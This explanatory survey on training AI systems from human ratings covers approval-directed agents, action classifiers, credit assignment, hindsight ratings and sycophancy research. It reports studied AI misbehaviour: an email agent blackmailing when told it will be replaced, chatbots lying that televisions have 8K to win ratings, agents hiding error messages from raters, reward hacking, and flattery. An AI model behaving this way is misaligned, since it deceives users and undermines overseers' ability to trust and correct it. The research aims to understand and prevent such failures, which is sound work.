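Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, proposed an agent that predicts the overseer's judgement before each action. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* sets out his idea with an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating:

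a* = the action a that maximises E[ Hugh's rating of a after long thought ].

Hugh does not normally rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once.

Unlike a system that learns only from ratings after the fact, Arthur can reject an action that nobody has ever taken, as long as he correctly predicts that Hugh would object. A reward model can also score an untried action, but one trained on hearts predicts only hearts, and predicting a considered judgement requires examples of such judgements, which take much longer to collect. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes a hypothetical case in which people spend perhaps a week on one, with help from existing AI systems.

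The drawback is that Arthur has only as much foresight as Hugh. In chess, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good, even when Arthur could find better ones. Christiano hopes to offset this by giving Hugh more time, assistants and computing power.

How Hugh rates actions also matters. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose instead that Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for unnecessary caution and −1,000 for driving onto the bridge when it collapses. The expected rating of driving is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, and Arthur stays put. Hugh can also fix the problem by rating each action based on what Arthur knew at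 the time.

Christiano argues on Arbital that agents of this kind tolerate errors well. Even a system with a very vague understanding of people could guess that they would not approve of being killed. The right interpretation of human preferences sits in a wide "crater" of good-enough interpretations, and an agent that lands anywhere in it will keep asking questions and improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI safety, objected to this. As Christiano reports it, a system that learns to predict people might infer that humans approve of whatever maximises expected utility, for some definition of utility. That rule could fit the examples well. But the values the system learned would differ from real human values, and the action that scored highest under them might kill the users or do something else irreversible. The system would take that action because it predicted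 that people would approve.

Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction of what a human would say. The disagreement is therefore about how hard it is for a system to notice that such a prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain. He thinks it is fairly easy, because people clearly do not endorse actions that would kill them.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same page, thought the answer depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A predictor that is right about normal cases may be good enough if the agent chooses among things people normally do, but an agent that searches widely for the highest predicted rating is likely to find unusual actions that the predictor badly overrates. The Road Runner agent in Saunders and colleagues' experiment supports Carey on a small scale, because it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker's predictions failed. Today's language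 models can predict much better what people would object to, which makes Christiano's reply stronger than when he wrote it. But Carey's concern remains, because a wide search can exploit even a few errors. When the stakes are high, Christiano himself would not use a version that learns approval from examples. He would have Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur's prediction is correct.

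Commercial agents now use a simpler version of the idea. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the main alternative to constantly asking the user for permission is often review by a language model that users have little control over. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Arthur would compare all the available actions, while the classifier only accepts or rejects the action the agent has chosen.

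In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116, and the rate held however long the session had run. This rate does not measure how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

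### Training caution in advance

The method that takes the least human time is to train general caution into the system before anyone uses it. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) had a model do nearly all of this work itself. The researchers gave it a document describing how it should behave and a short list of topics and threats. The model wrote dilemmas in pairs, changing one important fact between the two, such as whether the user had authorised an action. It then answered them and graded its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the results.

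The training used only written dilemmas, but the model also behaved better when it acted as an agent. In a simulation where an email agent learns that it will be replaced, the rate of blackmail and other unethical acts fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On a test of harmful requests, the model's harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and it did not refuse more harmless requests. But the harm score rose to 26.7 when the researchers rewarded the model only for following the document and left out the grading criteria written for each dilemma.

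These tests measure safety in general, and most of them concern actions that a model should recognise as wrong. This kind of caution would help with the salary spreadsheet, but less with slips like the $HOME deletions. A system that writes the dilemmas, answers them and marks its own answers may also miss the same dangers at each step.

### Loosening approval in stages

A developer can start with close approval and relax it as the system builds up a record. Utah is testing this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the state approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

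1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

Only the first 100 patients have a physician check their prescription before they receive it. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If the figure were exactly 96% and each patient received one prescription, the physician would change about four of the first 100. At the same rate, about 20 patients in the next stage would receive a treatment the physician would have changed, and it might take a day for anyone to notice. Many of those disagreements would be matters of taste.

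Rare errors are harder to find. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 patients and a 39% chance among 500. If the physician finds no errors in the first stage, that is good evidence against common errors but only weak evidence against rare ones. Once the physician sees only a sample, most rare errors will go unreviewed. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and reviewers then sample about 10%, so they would see one error in ten on average.

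The acne pilot can use this schedule mainly because its mistakes are easy to reverse. The system chooses from pre-approved treatments, prescribes no oral drugs and does not handle severe acne. If a physician objects the next day, the patient can usually stop using the cream. With a drug whose first dose could cause permanent harm, the same schedule would leave every patient after the first 100 exposed to that harm.

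Utah's approach had critics before the acne pilot began. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objected to staged designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description also fits the acne pilot. But continuous review has the weakness that Anthropic measured in its testers. A physician who agrees with 96% of prescriptions has nearly as little reason to look closely as a programmer who approves 97% of prompts, so a longer first stage would not necessarily catch more mistakes.

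## Deciding when to ask and which action a rating refers to

Because most ratings arrive after the system has acted, the developer has to decide how long to wait before asking for one and which action to credit or blame for it. An immediate rating is easy to match to an action but comes before anybody knows how the action turned out. A later rating can reflect the outcome, but it is harder to tell which action it refers to.

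### Matching a button press to an action

Matching a rating to an action is hard even when the delay is under a second. In Mountain Car, a standard test for learning programs, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train the car by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The car chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so it had chosen several more by the time a trainer saw a mistake and pressed the key.

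Their method, TAMER, predicts the trainer's scores and assumes that each press refers to a single action. It doesn't know which one, so it gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. The probabilities come from a curve f that describes how long people take to react. If an action began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it, then

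credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b.

The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds because they assumed nobody reacts faster than that. For the car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

Take a slower system, whose actions last half a second each, and a trainer whose reaction time is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds. The trainer presses the "bad" key at 3.0 seconds. Whatever prompted the press must have happened between 1.8 and 2.8 seconds, a window one second long, and each action's share is the part of that window it fills:

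| Action | Time inside the window | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.0 s | 0.2 s | 20% |
| 2.0 to 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 50% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 s | 0.3 s | 30% |

If the harmful action started at 1.5 seconds, it gets only a fifth of the blame, and two harmless actions get the rest.

Repetition usually corrects this. When the harmful action recurs among different actions, it gets some of the blame every time, while the rest is spread across the others. But repetition doesn't help if the same harmless action always comes next. An agent that always prints "Done" straight after deleting a folder could learn to stop printing "Done" sooner than it learns to stop deleting folders.

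The method also depends on a good estimate of the trainer's reaction time. If the trainer in this example took two seconds to notice the harm, the method would assign all the blame to actions that didn't cause it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *GUIDE* that researchers assume inconsistent delays across studies. They had trainers continuously hover a mouse over a scale, which produces a rating at every step and lets the system assume one constant delay. Ten minutes of this feedback raised success rates by up to 30% compared with learning without a person. However, it requires the trainer's constant attention, which would be unreasonable to ask of somebody using an email assistant.

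When actions are slow enough, it is clear which one a rating refers to. Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on the puzzle game Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a piece. Placements happen less than once a second, so each rating could apply to a single placement. By their third game, the trained programs cleared about 66 lines. A conventional trial-and-error learner that the researchers built cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

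### Why TAMER ignores future ratings

Reinforcement learning normally counts future rewards as well as the current one. It adds them up as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future matters. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. TAMER sets γ to 0 and simply takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

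Knox and Stone reasoned that learning from immediate ratings need not be short-sighted, because the trainer has already looked ahead. A trainer who sees the car roll backwards to gain momentum presses the "good" key because they know this will help the car get up the hill. A summary of the project at UT Austin describes such feedback as "a complete judgement on the long-term desirability of recent behavior". If the rating already accounts for long-term effects, the system doesn't need to work out which of its past actions led to a distant success.

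Counting the future twice can even be harmful. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that people tend to give more praise than criticism. Suppose a trainer gives a robot one point for each step that looks about right, and the session ends when the robot reaches a door ten steps away. A robot that tries to maximize its total future praise has an incentive to avoid the door, because walking straight there earns only ten points, while wandering nearby can earn points indefinitely. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. Their experiments supported ignoring future ratings in tasks that end at a goal, although systems that considered future ratings could learn well when the task continued after the goal.

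TAMER's shortcut works only as well as the trainer can predict an action's consequences. It's easy to see where a toy car is heading, but a user who gives a thumbs-up to an email "with the numbers attached" may not know that the attachment lists everyone's salary. With γ at 0, later bad ratings don't lower the value of having sent it. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

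### Ratings that move with the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a system improves. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, in which raters scored improvement, supports this. Their explanation is that people rate an action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is how well things go if the system takes action a in situation s, and V(s) is how well they go on average with its current behavior. Suppose an email is worth 5 out of 10. If the assistant usually writes emails worth 3, the email's advantage is +2 and the user is pleased. If six months later the assistant usually writes emails worth 7, the same email has an advantage of −2 and the user complains. TAMER would treat the two reactions as conflicting measurements of one fixed quantity.

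MacGlashan and colleagues based their learning method, COACH, on this idea. It uses the rating directly to make the action more or less likely, without storing it as a fact about the action. Advantage also shrinks to zero as an action becomes habitual, which fits the way trainers stop praising what they have come to expect. In tests on a real robot, they found that TAMER could unlearn what it had been taught because it didn't allow for fading praise.

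The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a trainer's reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds covered between 6 and 24 decisions. COACH shifts every rating back by a fixed number of steps and then spreads it over earlier decisions, with less going to older ones. The trainer can choose how far back a rating reaches.

A missing rating is hard to interpret. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in several TAMER studies people gave many ratings early in training and very few afterwards. They may have been satisfied, tired or out of the room. TAMER therefore learns nothing from silence, whereas Meta's model of users' hearts counted every reply without a heart as a 0. A developer who pools a year of ratings should also record which version of the system earned each one, since a four-star email from a bad assistant may be quite different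 from a four-star email from a good one.

### When a task takes a hundred steps

Matching ratings to actions is a problem again with today's agents, on a much larger scale. Coding agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more turns and process 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on a single task, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. Research agents run experiments that last for days. A reaction-time curve doesn't help here because the person often sees only the finished work.

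A common training method has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt at the end. Each attempt's credit is

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every token the agent wrote in that attempt gets the same credit. If one attempt in four succeeds, everything in it gets about +1.73 and everything in the other three gets about −0.58. If all four succeed, or all four fail, every A is zero and the agent learns nothing.

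Suppose the email assistant's task is to agree a new date with Dana. In the one successful attempt, it sends her the wrong spreadsheet at step 4 and apologises at step 5. Both steps get +1.73. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a final score gives errors and later repairs the same credit. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) adds that training on such a score suppresses useful steps in failed attempts. More attempts would help if sending the wrong file made success less likely. But Dana can agree to a new date whichever spreadsheet she receives, so the score might never reveal the mistake.

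Researchers are looking for better evidence about individual steps. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses the user's next message, which often amounts to a rating. For example, "No, I meant Friday" refers fairly clearly to the reply before it. However, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) warns that a follow-up message may judge earlier work, which later work may have partly overwritten.

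Other methods use a language model to decide which steps deserve credit. *DRACO* (2026) gives a model the record of a task with a list of pass and fail verdicts, and asks which steps caused each one. If the agent failed to do something, the model must choose the step where the agent should have done it. The instructions require the model to choose at least one step for every verdict, so it will choose one even when no single step was at fault.

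In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent cites the turns it considers critical when it summarises its progress. The method also checks how the cited actions differ between successful and failed attempts, so credit doesn't depend only on the agent's own choices. It outperformed the strongest competing methods on search and research tasks.

These results mostly come from tasks with a definite right answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that researchers have tested credit-assignment methods only on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, and that credit assignment remains largely unsolved when the reward is an uncertain estimate. A reward model trained on satisfaction ratings produces such an estimate.

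### What an immediate rating measures

Even a rating matched to the right action may not measure how much that action helped the user. When a chatbot recommends a television, the benefit depends on which television the user buys and whether it does what they need. A user who rates the advice at the end of the conversation has to predict that benefit, and much of their information comes from the chatbot. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards a system for making people too optimistic.

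They separate two quantities. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, averaged over what the user believes after the conversation:

foresight value = E[ benefit ], using the user's beliefs.

The hindsight value is the benefit averaged over what a model of the world predicts, where that model has not seen the conversation:

hindsight value = E[ benefit ], using the separate model's beliefs.

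The chatbot's words can raise the foresight value even if the television stays the same, but they can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop with ten types of product. Each customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see every product's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. A large language model played the customers and judged in which of two conversations the chatbot gave better service. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as chatbots.

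They scored the result for the customer separately from the ratings:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the customer pays $1,500 for another suitable one, the score is 0.67.

Now suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. An honest chatbot tells the customer so, and the customer buys nothing. A dishonest one says that option A has 8K and is the cheapest that does. The customer is 90% sure this is true, so they expect a benefit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and buy option A.

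| Reply | Expected benefit when rated at once | Actual benefit when rated after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "None of these has 8K" | 0 | 0 |
| "Option A has 8K" | 0.8 | −1 |

If customers' ratings follow these numbers, immediate ratings train the chatbot to lie, while later ratings train it to tell the truth. On this scale, the false reply gets the higher immediate rating whenever the customer thinks it is more likely than not to be true.

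The trained chatbots behaved much like this. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the benefit to customers fell. One chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average benefit of −0.71. In an example like the one above, it told the customer that two televisions had 8K when neither did.

### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Waiting for real deliveries would be slow and would leave real customers with bad purchases. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what happened after the customer's decision, and showed the rater that outcome before asking for a rating. A customer who had bought option A would learn that its screen was not 8K. The resulting rating is a hindsight rating, meaning one given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences.

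Training on hindsight ratings instead of immediate ones raised the average benefit to customers from −0.71 to 0.18. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings had an average rating of only 0.41, lower than the other chatbot's, so a developer who compared the two on ratings alone would have chosen the one that was worse for customers. With a different training algorithm, the average benefit was −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for hindsight ratings. The researchers saw the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

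The benefit was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very good. Liang and colleagues explain that a simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. This is true of the chatbot's words, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit a fixed error. If the simulator wrongly treats all of one brand's televisions as having 8K, training will favour whatever steers customers to that brand. The agents that found gaps in the Atari Blocker exploited errors of this kind.

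The researchers then tested two of their chatbots on 200 participants recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
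|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome. Their first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well those people did, but their first ratings of the other chatbot clearly did. An immediate rating is therefore more informative about an honest system than about one already trained to please.

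Hindsight was easier in the study than it usually is, because participants had one clear requirement and learned within minutes whether the product met it. Someone who buys a refrigerator because a chatbot exaggerated its energy efficiency may never find out. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. A system trained this way might not be penalized for being too cautious.

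How long to wait depends on how far ahead the consequences lie. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees the first N steps of what follows, the error from ignoring later steps is at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in total benefit. With γ = 0.9, that limit is 90% for an immediate rating, 31% after ten steps and less than 1% after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still 60% after 50 steps. If a step is a week, a year may be long enough to judge a television but probably not a pension plan.

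### Waiting for real consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a broader case for learning from what actually happens. They use the term "human prejudgement" for ratings that people give without seeing the consequences, such as an expert's approval of a cake recipe. A person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is also giving a human rating, but Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward, since it depends on how the cake turned out.

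They argue, in part, that a system trained on prejudgement cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, because they will mark it down before it has a chance to work. The Atari researchers' simulated robots could learn a backflip because people recognise one when they see it, but a scientist may not recognise a good experiment until the results are in.

Silver and Sutton would also use measurements that don't involve ratings, such as exam results for a language tutor, or heart rate, sleep and step counts for a fitness coach. Any one of these can mislead. A coach rewarded only for lowering a resting heart rate might recommend a drug that slows the heart. They therefore suggest using a neural network to combine several measurements according to the user's goal, and occasionally adjusting the network based on the user's satisfaction. The system's aim would then depend on a few ratings,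 while most of its training would come from the measurements.

This is a more suitable use of satisfaction, but it still leaves open when to ask. A user who is delighted after a week of flattering coaching could adjust the reward in the wrong direction. Exam results also arrive after months of lessons, which makes it even harder to match them to particular actions. Byrnes, in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, doubts that the approach would produce safe agents at all.

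In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried collecting late ratings from ordinary chatbot use with a browser extension they built. The extension asks for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as shopping, travel or homework. If the user later opens an email that looks related, such as a hotel booking, the extension shows the original conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

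Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Users changed their rating of trust in the answer in 40 of the 71 cases and lowered it in 32 of those. They changed their accuracy rating in 23 cases and lowered it in 20. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, so an immediate rating would have counted the answer as a success, but one of the colleagues then pointed out that the policy had been repealed.

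With so few people, this is weak evidence about how often opinions change. Of the five reported measures, only trust showed a statistically significant shift, and only just (p = 0.045). Asking twice may also have influenced the answers, since one participant said the repeated questions made them more suspicious of the chatbot's constant agreement. Some changes were for the better, as when a teaching assistant consulted several papers after a conversation and raised its scores for accuracy and relevance.

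Late ratings were expensive to collect in the study. Participants received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 for every pair of ratings, whereas a thumbs press costs the developer almost nothing. Even so, 61% of the conversations never got a second rating. The extension also missed conversations on phones, and it could detect consequences only if they produced a related email. Companies can cheaply measure retention, meaning whether users come back in later weeks, but that gives little information about any one answer.

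Late ratings also slow training down. A developer who updates a model every five hours, as Cursor can, would release eight or nine new versions during a 44-hour wait. The rating would then apply to a version that nobody uses any more, and any fault it revealed could have been affecting other people for almost two days.

A developer can make it easier to match ratings to actions by asking about a particular action, as the browser extension does. If the question is "Does the television you bought on Tuesday have 8K?", the developer doesn't need a reaction-time curve to work out which action the answer refers to. But the answer doesn't show whether the advice caused the result. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, needed help from YouTube and was disappointed with the meal. A low rating for that recipe might partly reflect the participant's cooking.

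It makes sense to ask for late ratings where early ones are least reliable. A user can tell immediately whether an email is too curt, and would only remember it less clearly after a week. But a user can't tell right away whether a hotel is quiet or a tax form is correct, so the developer should ask again after the stay or after the tax office has replied. If the harm would be permanent by then, it is safer to have raters judge simulated outcomes, because they can see the unsuitable television or the leaked salaries before any real person is affected.

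## How training on ratings rewards looking good

Suppose a user has written an angry message to Dana and asks the email assistant whether it is fair. However well the developer times the rating, it will depend both on how much the reply helps and on how good the reply looks. Write the rating as

R = V + A,

where V is the reply's true value to the user and A is appearance, meaning how much better or worse the reply looks to the rater than it is. Training uses only R. A reply can earn a high rating by being useful or by looking useful, so training that favours high ratings favours both. Gaming the rater means raising ratings by means that do not make the behaviour better for the person. In this notation, it means raising A without raising V.

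### How much of the improvement is real

Suppose the assistant writes 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest rating. Let V and A follow bell curves, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 for V and 2 for A, so that replies differ more in how they look than in how much they help. If ρ is the correlation between V and A, the standard deviation of the rating is SD(R) = √(5 + 4ρ), and the chosen reply beats the average one by

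gain in rating = 1.766 × SD(R),

gain in value = 1.766 × (1 + 2ρ) / SD(R).

The number 1.766 is how many standard deviations the best of 16 random draws lies above the mean, on average.

| Correlation between value and appearance | Gain in rating | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 3.1 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

With no correlation, selecting on ratings picks a reply that is more useful than average, although four fifths of the rise in rating comes from appearance. With a correlation of −0.6, the rating still rises by 2.8 points, but the chosen reply is slightly less useful than average. A developer who looks only at ratings sees a healthy rise in both cases.

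Value falls whenever the correlation is below −0.5, the negative of V's spread divided by A's spread. If replies differed as much in usefulness as in appearance, the threshold would be −1 and selection could not lower their average usefulness. The danger is therefore greatest where people can easily tell which replies are pleasing but struggle to tell which are useful.

Being useful and looking good conflict most when the truth is unwelcome. If the message to Dana is unfair, telling the user so is more useful but less pleasing than leaving it out. Fixing a spelling mistake involves no such conflict. Training on ratings could therefore improve the assistant on most requests but make it worse on those where the user is wrong.

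Stronger selection magnifies whatever effect selection already has. With a correlation of −0.6, keeping the highest-rated of 1,000 replies instead of 16 raises the rating by 5.2 and lowers value by 0.4. When the distributions aren't bell curves, the effect can also change direction as selection gets stronger, so early improvement doesn't guarantee later improvement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a few rare bad replies with extremely high rewards can come to dominate as training optimizes harder, even if bad replies score worse on average.

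Adding more raters would not necessarily correct the bias either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistency in two sets of human feedback systematically leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### When a rating cannot be gamed

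An imperfect rating would still be safe to use if raising it never made things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when such a rating exists. It compares a true reward with a proxy, which training uses in its place. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward.

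Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second robot. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms with a higher score is never worth less to the owner.

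That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose a robot cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days. Its average proxy score is 0.5, and its work is worth an average of 0.5 points a day. That proxy score is higher than the 0 given to a robot that cleans only the kitchen every day, even though the kitchen work is worth 1 point a day.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This holds even among policies that score close to the maximum. Training a language model adjusts probabilities, so the randomised case applies, and a satisfaction rating is unsafe if it ranks any policies differently from their true value.

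The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training will find the bad policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy's only flaw is that it overlooks some very good behaviour. In their example, the score for a robot learning to wash dishes would give no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to do that by accident. They advise limiting how strongly training optimizes a learned reward and testing the resulting policy before using it.

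### Why deception needs no intent

A system can learn to mislead raters without any plan to do so. Shapira and colleagues start from the ideal solution of the standard RLHF problem, in which training raises the reward while keeping the policy close to where it began:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β sets how hard training pushes. Suppose a user states something false, the model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. With β = 1, the model will agree 40% of the time after training, and with β = 3, 83% of the time. The calculation multiplies and rescales probabilities. It would be the same if the model had no idea what a user was.

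The result here is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a person even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Shapira and colleagues prove that under light training any behaviour becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with the reward, meaning that the two tend to go together. The same rule explains why V fell in the table when its covariance with the rating was negative. They also find that training only amplifies such a bias, which comes from the raters' preferences by way of the reward model. In their computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this caused the models' behaviour to drift in every configuration tested.

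The result depends heavily on how often the model was sycophantic before training. If it agreed with the false statement in only 0.1% of replies, the same reward raises that to 0.3% with β = 1 and 2% with β = 3. A model that is already sure of its facts has few sycophantic replies to amplify, which is one reason to expect less sycophancy about capital cities than in personal advice.

### What raters cannot see

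Agents are harder to rate because much of their work happens out of sight. A user who asks an agent to install some software may see only a log, and the agent's actions affect what appears in it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when raters judge the whole job from what they can observe. In their model, the rater uses these observations to form a belief about what happened and rates the expected result under that belief, so training favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

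They identify two kinds of failure. Deceptive inflation means making raters overestimate the work in order to look better. In their example, an agent must install Nvidia's graphics drivers and a package called CUDA. It can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages. The following numbers are invented, but the logic is theirs. Say a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user will lose time finding it. A rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The rater's estimate is

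0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

Hiding the error raises the rating from −5 to −1.2 but lowers the true value from −5 to −6. Hiding it would lower the rating only if the rater thought there was more than a five-in-six chance that silence meant a hidden failure.

The opposite failure is overjustification, where the agent does worse work to prove that it has worked. Suppose it must install Python and NumPy, a mathematics package. A successful NumPy installation produces no message by default, but the agent can turn on detailed logging, which produces pages of text that the user would rather not read. Say a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log is worth 4, and skipping the job is worth 0. If the rater sees no message and thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeded or skipped the job, the quiet success earns only 2.5. That is less than the 4 it would earn with a long log, so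 the agent learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In these examples, a trusting rater encourages hidden errors and a suspicious one encourages clutter, so telling raters to be more sceptical may just replace one problem with the other. Lang and colleagues prove that if one policy looks best but is not, and another is best but does not look it, the first must show at least one of these failures compared with the second. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

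A partial remedy is to model what raters believe and correct for it. The researchers tried this on four versions of their examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while training that allowed for the raters' limited view found it in three. It failed in a version of the CUDA example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how much the rater would mind that setting. In practice, the developer would also have to guess what raters believe. Showing raters more is simpler where possible, and Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few labour-intensive judgements based on everything that happened with many easier ones based on part of it.

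### How people rate agreement

These arguments matter only if people do reward looking good. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises early evidence of this from Sharma and colleagues. They analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Training against models of those preferences sometimes made replies agree with the user at the expense of truth.

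Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, because they measured both how often models take the user's side and how this affects people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, most of which newer models have since replaced. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper reports that, across all the tests, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

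The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and half got one that didn't. Those who got the agreeable chatbot were about 25% more convinced afterwards that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

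People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments, and in the two that compared chatbots directly, they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. The effect on people's judgement of the conflict did not change when the tone was made warmer or more machine-like, or when people were told whether the reply came from a person or an AI.

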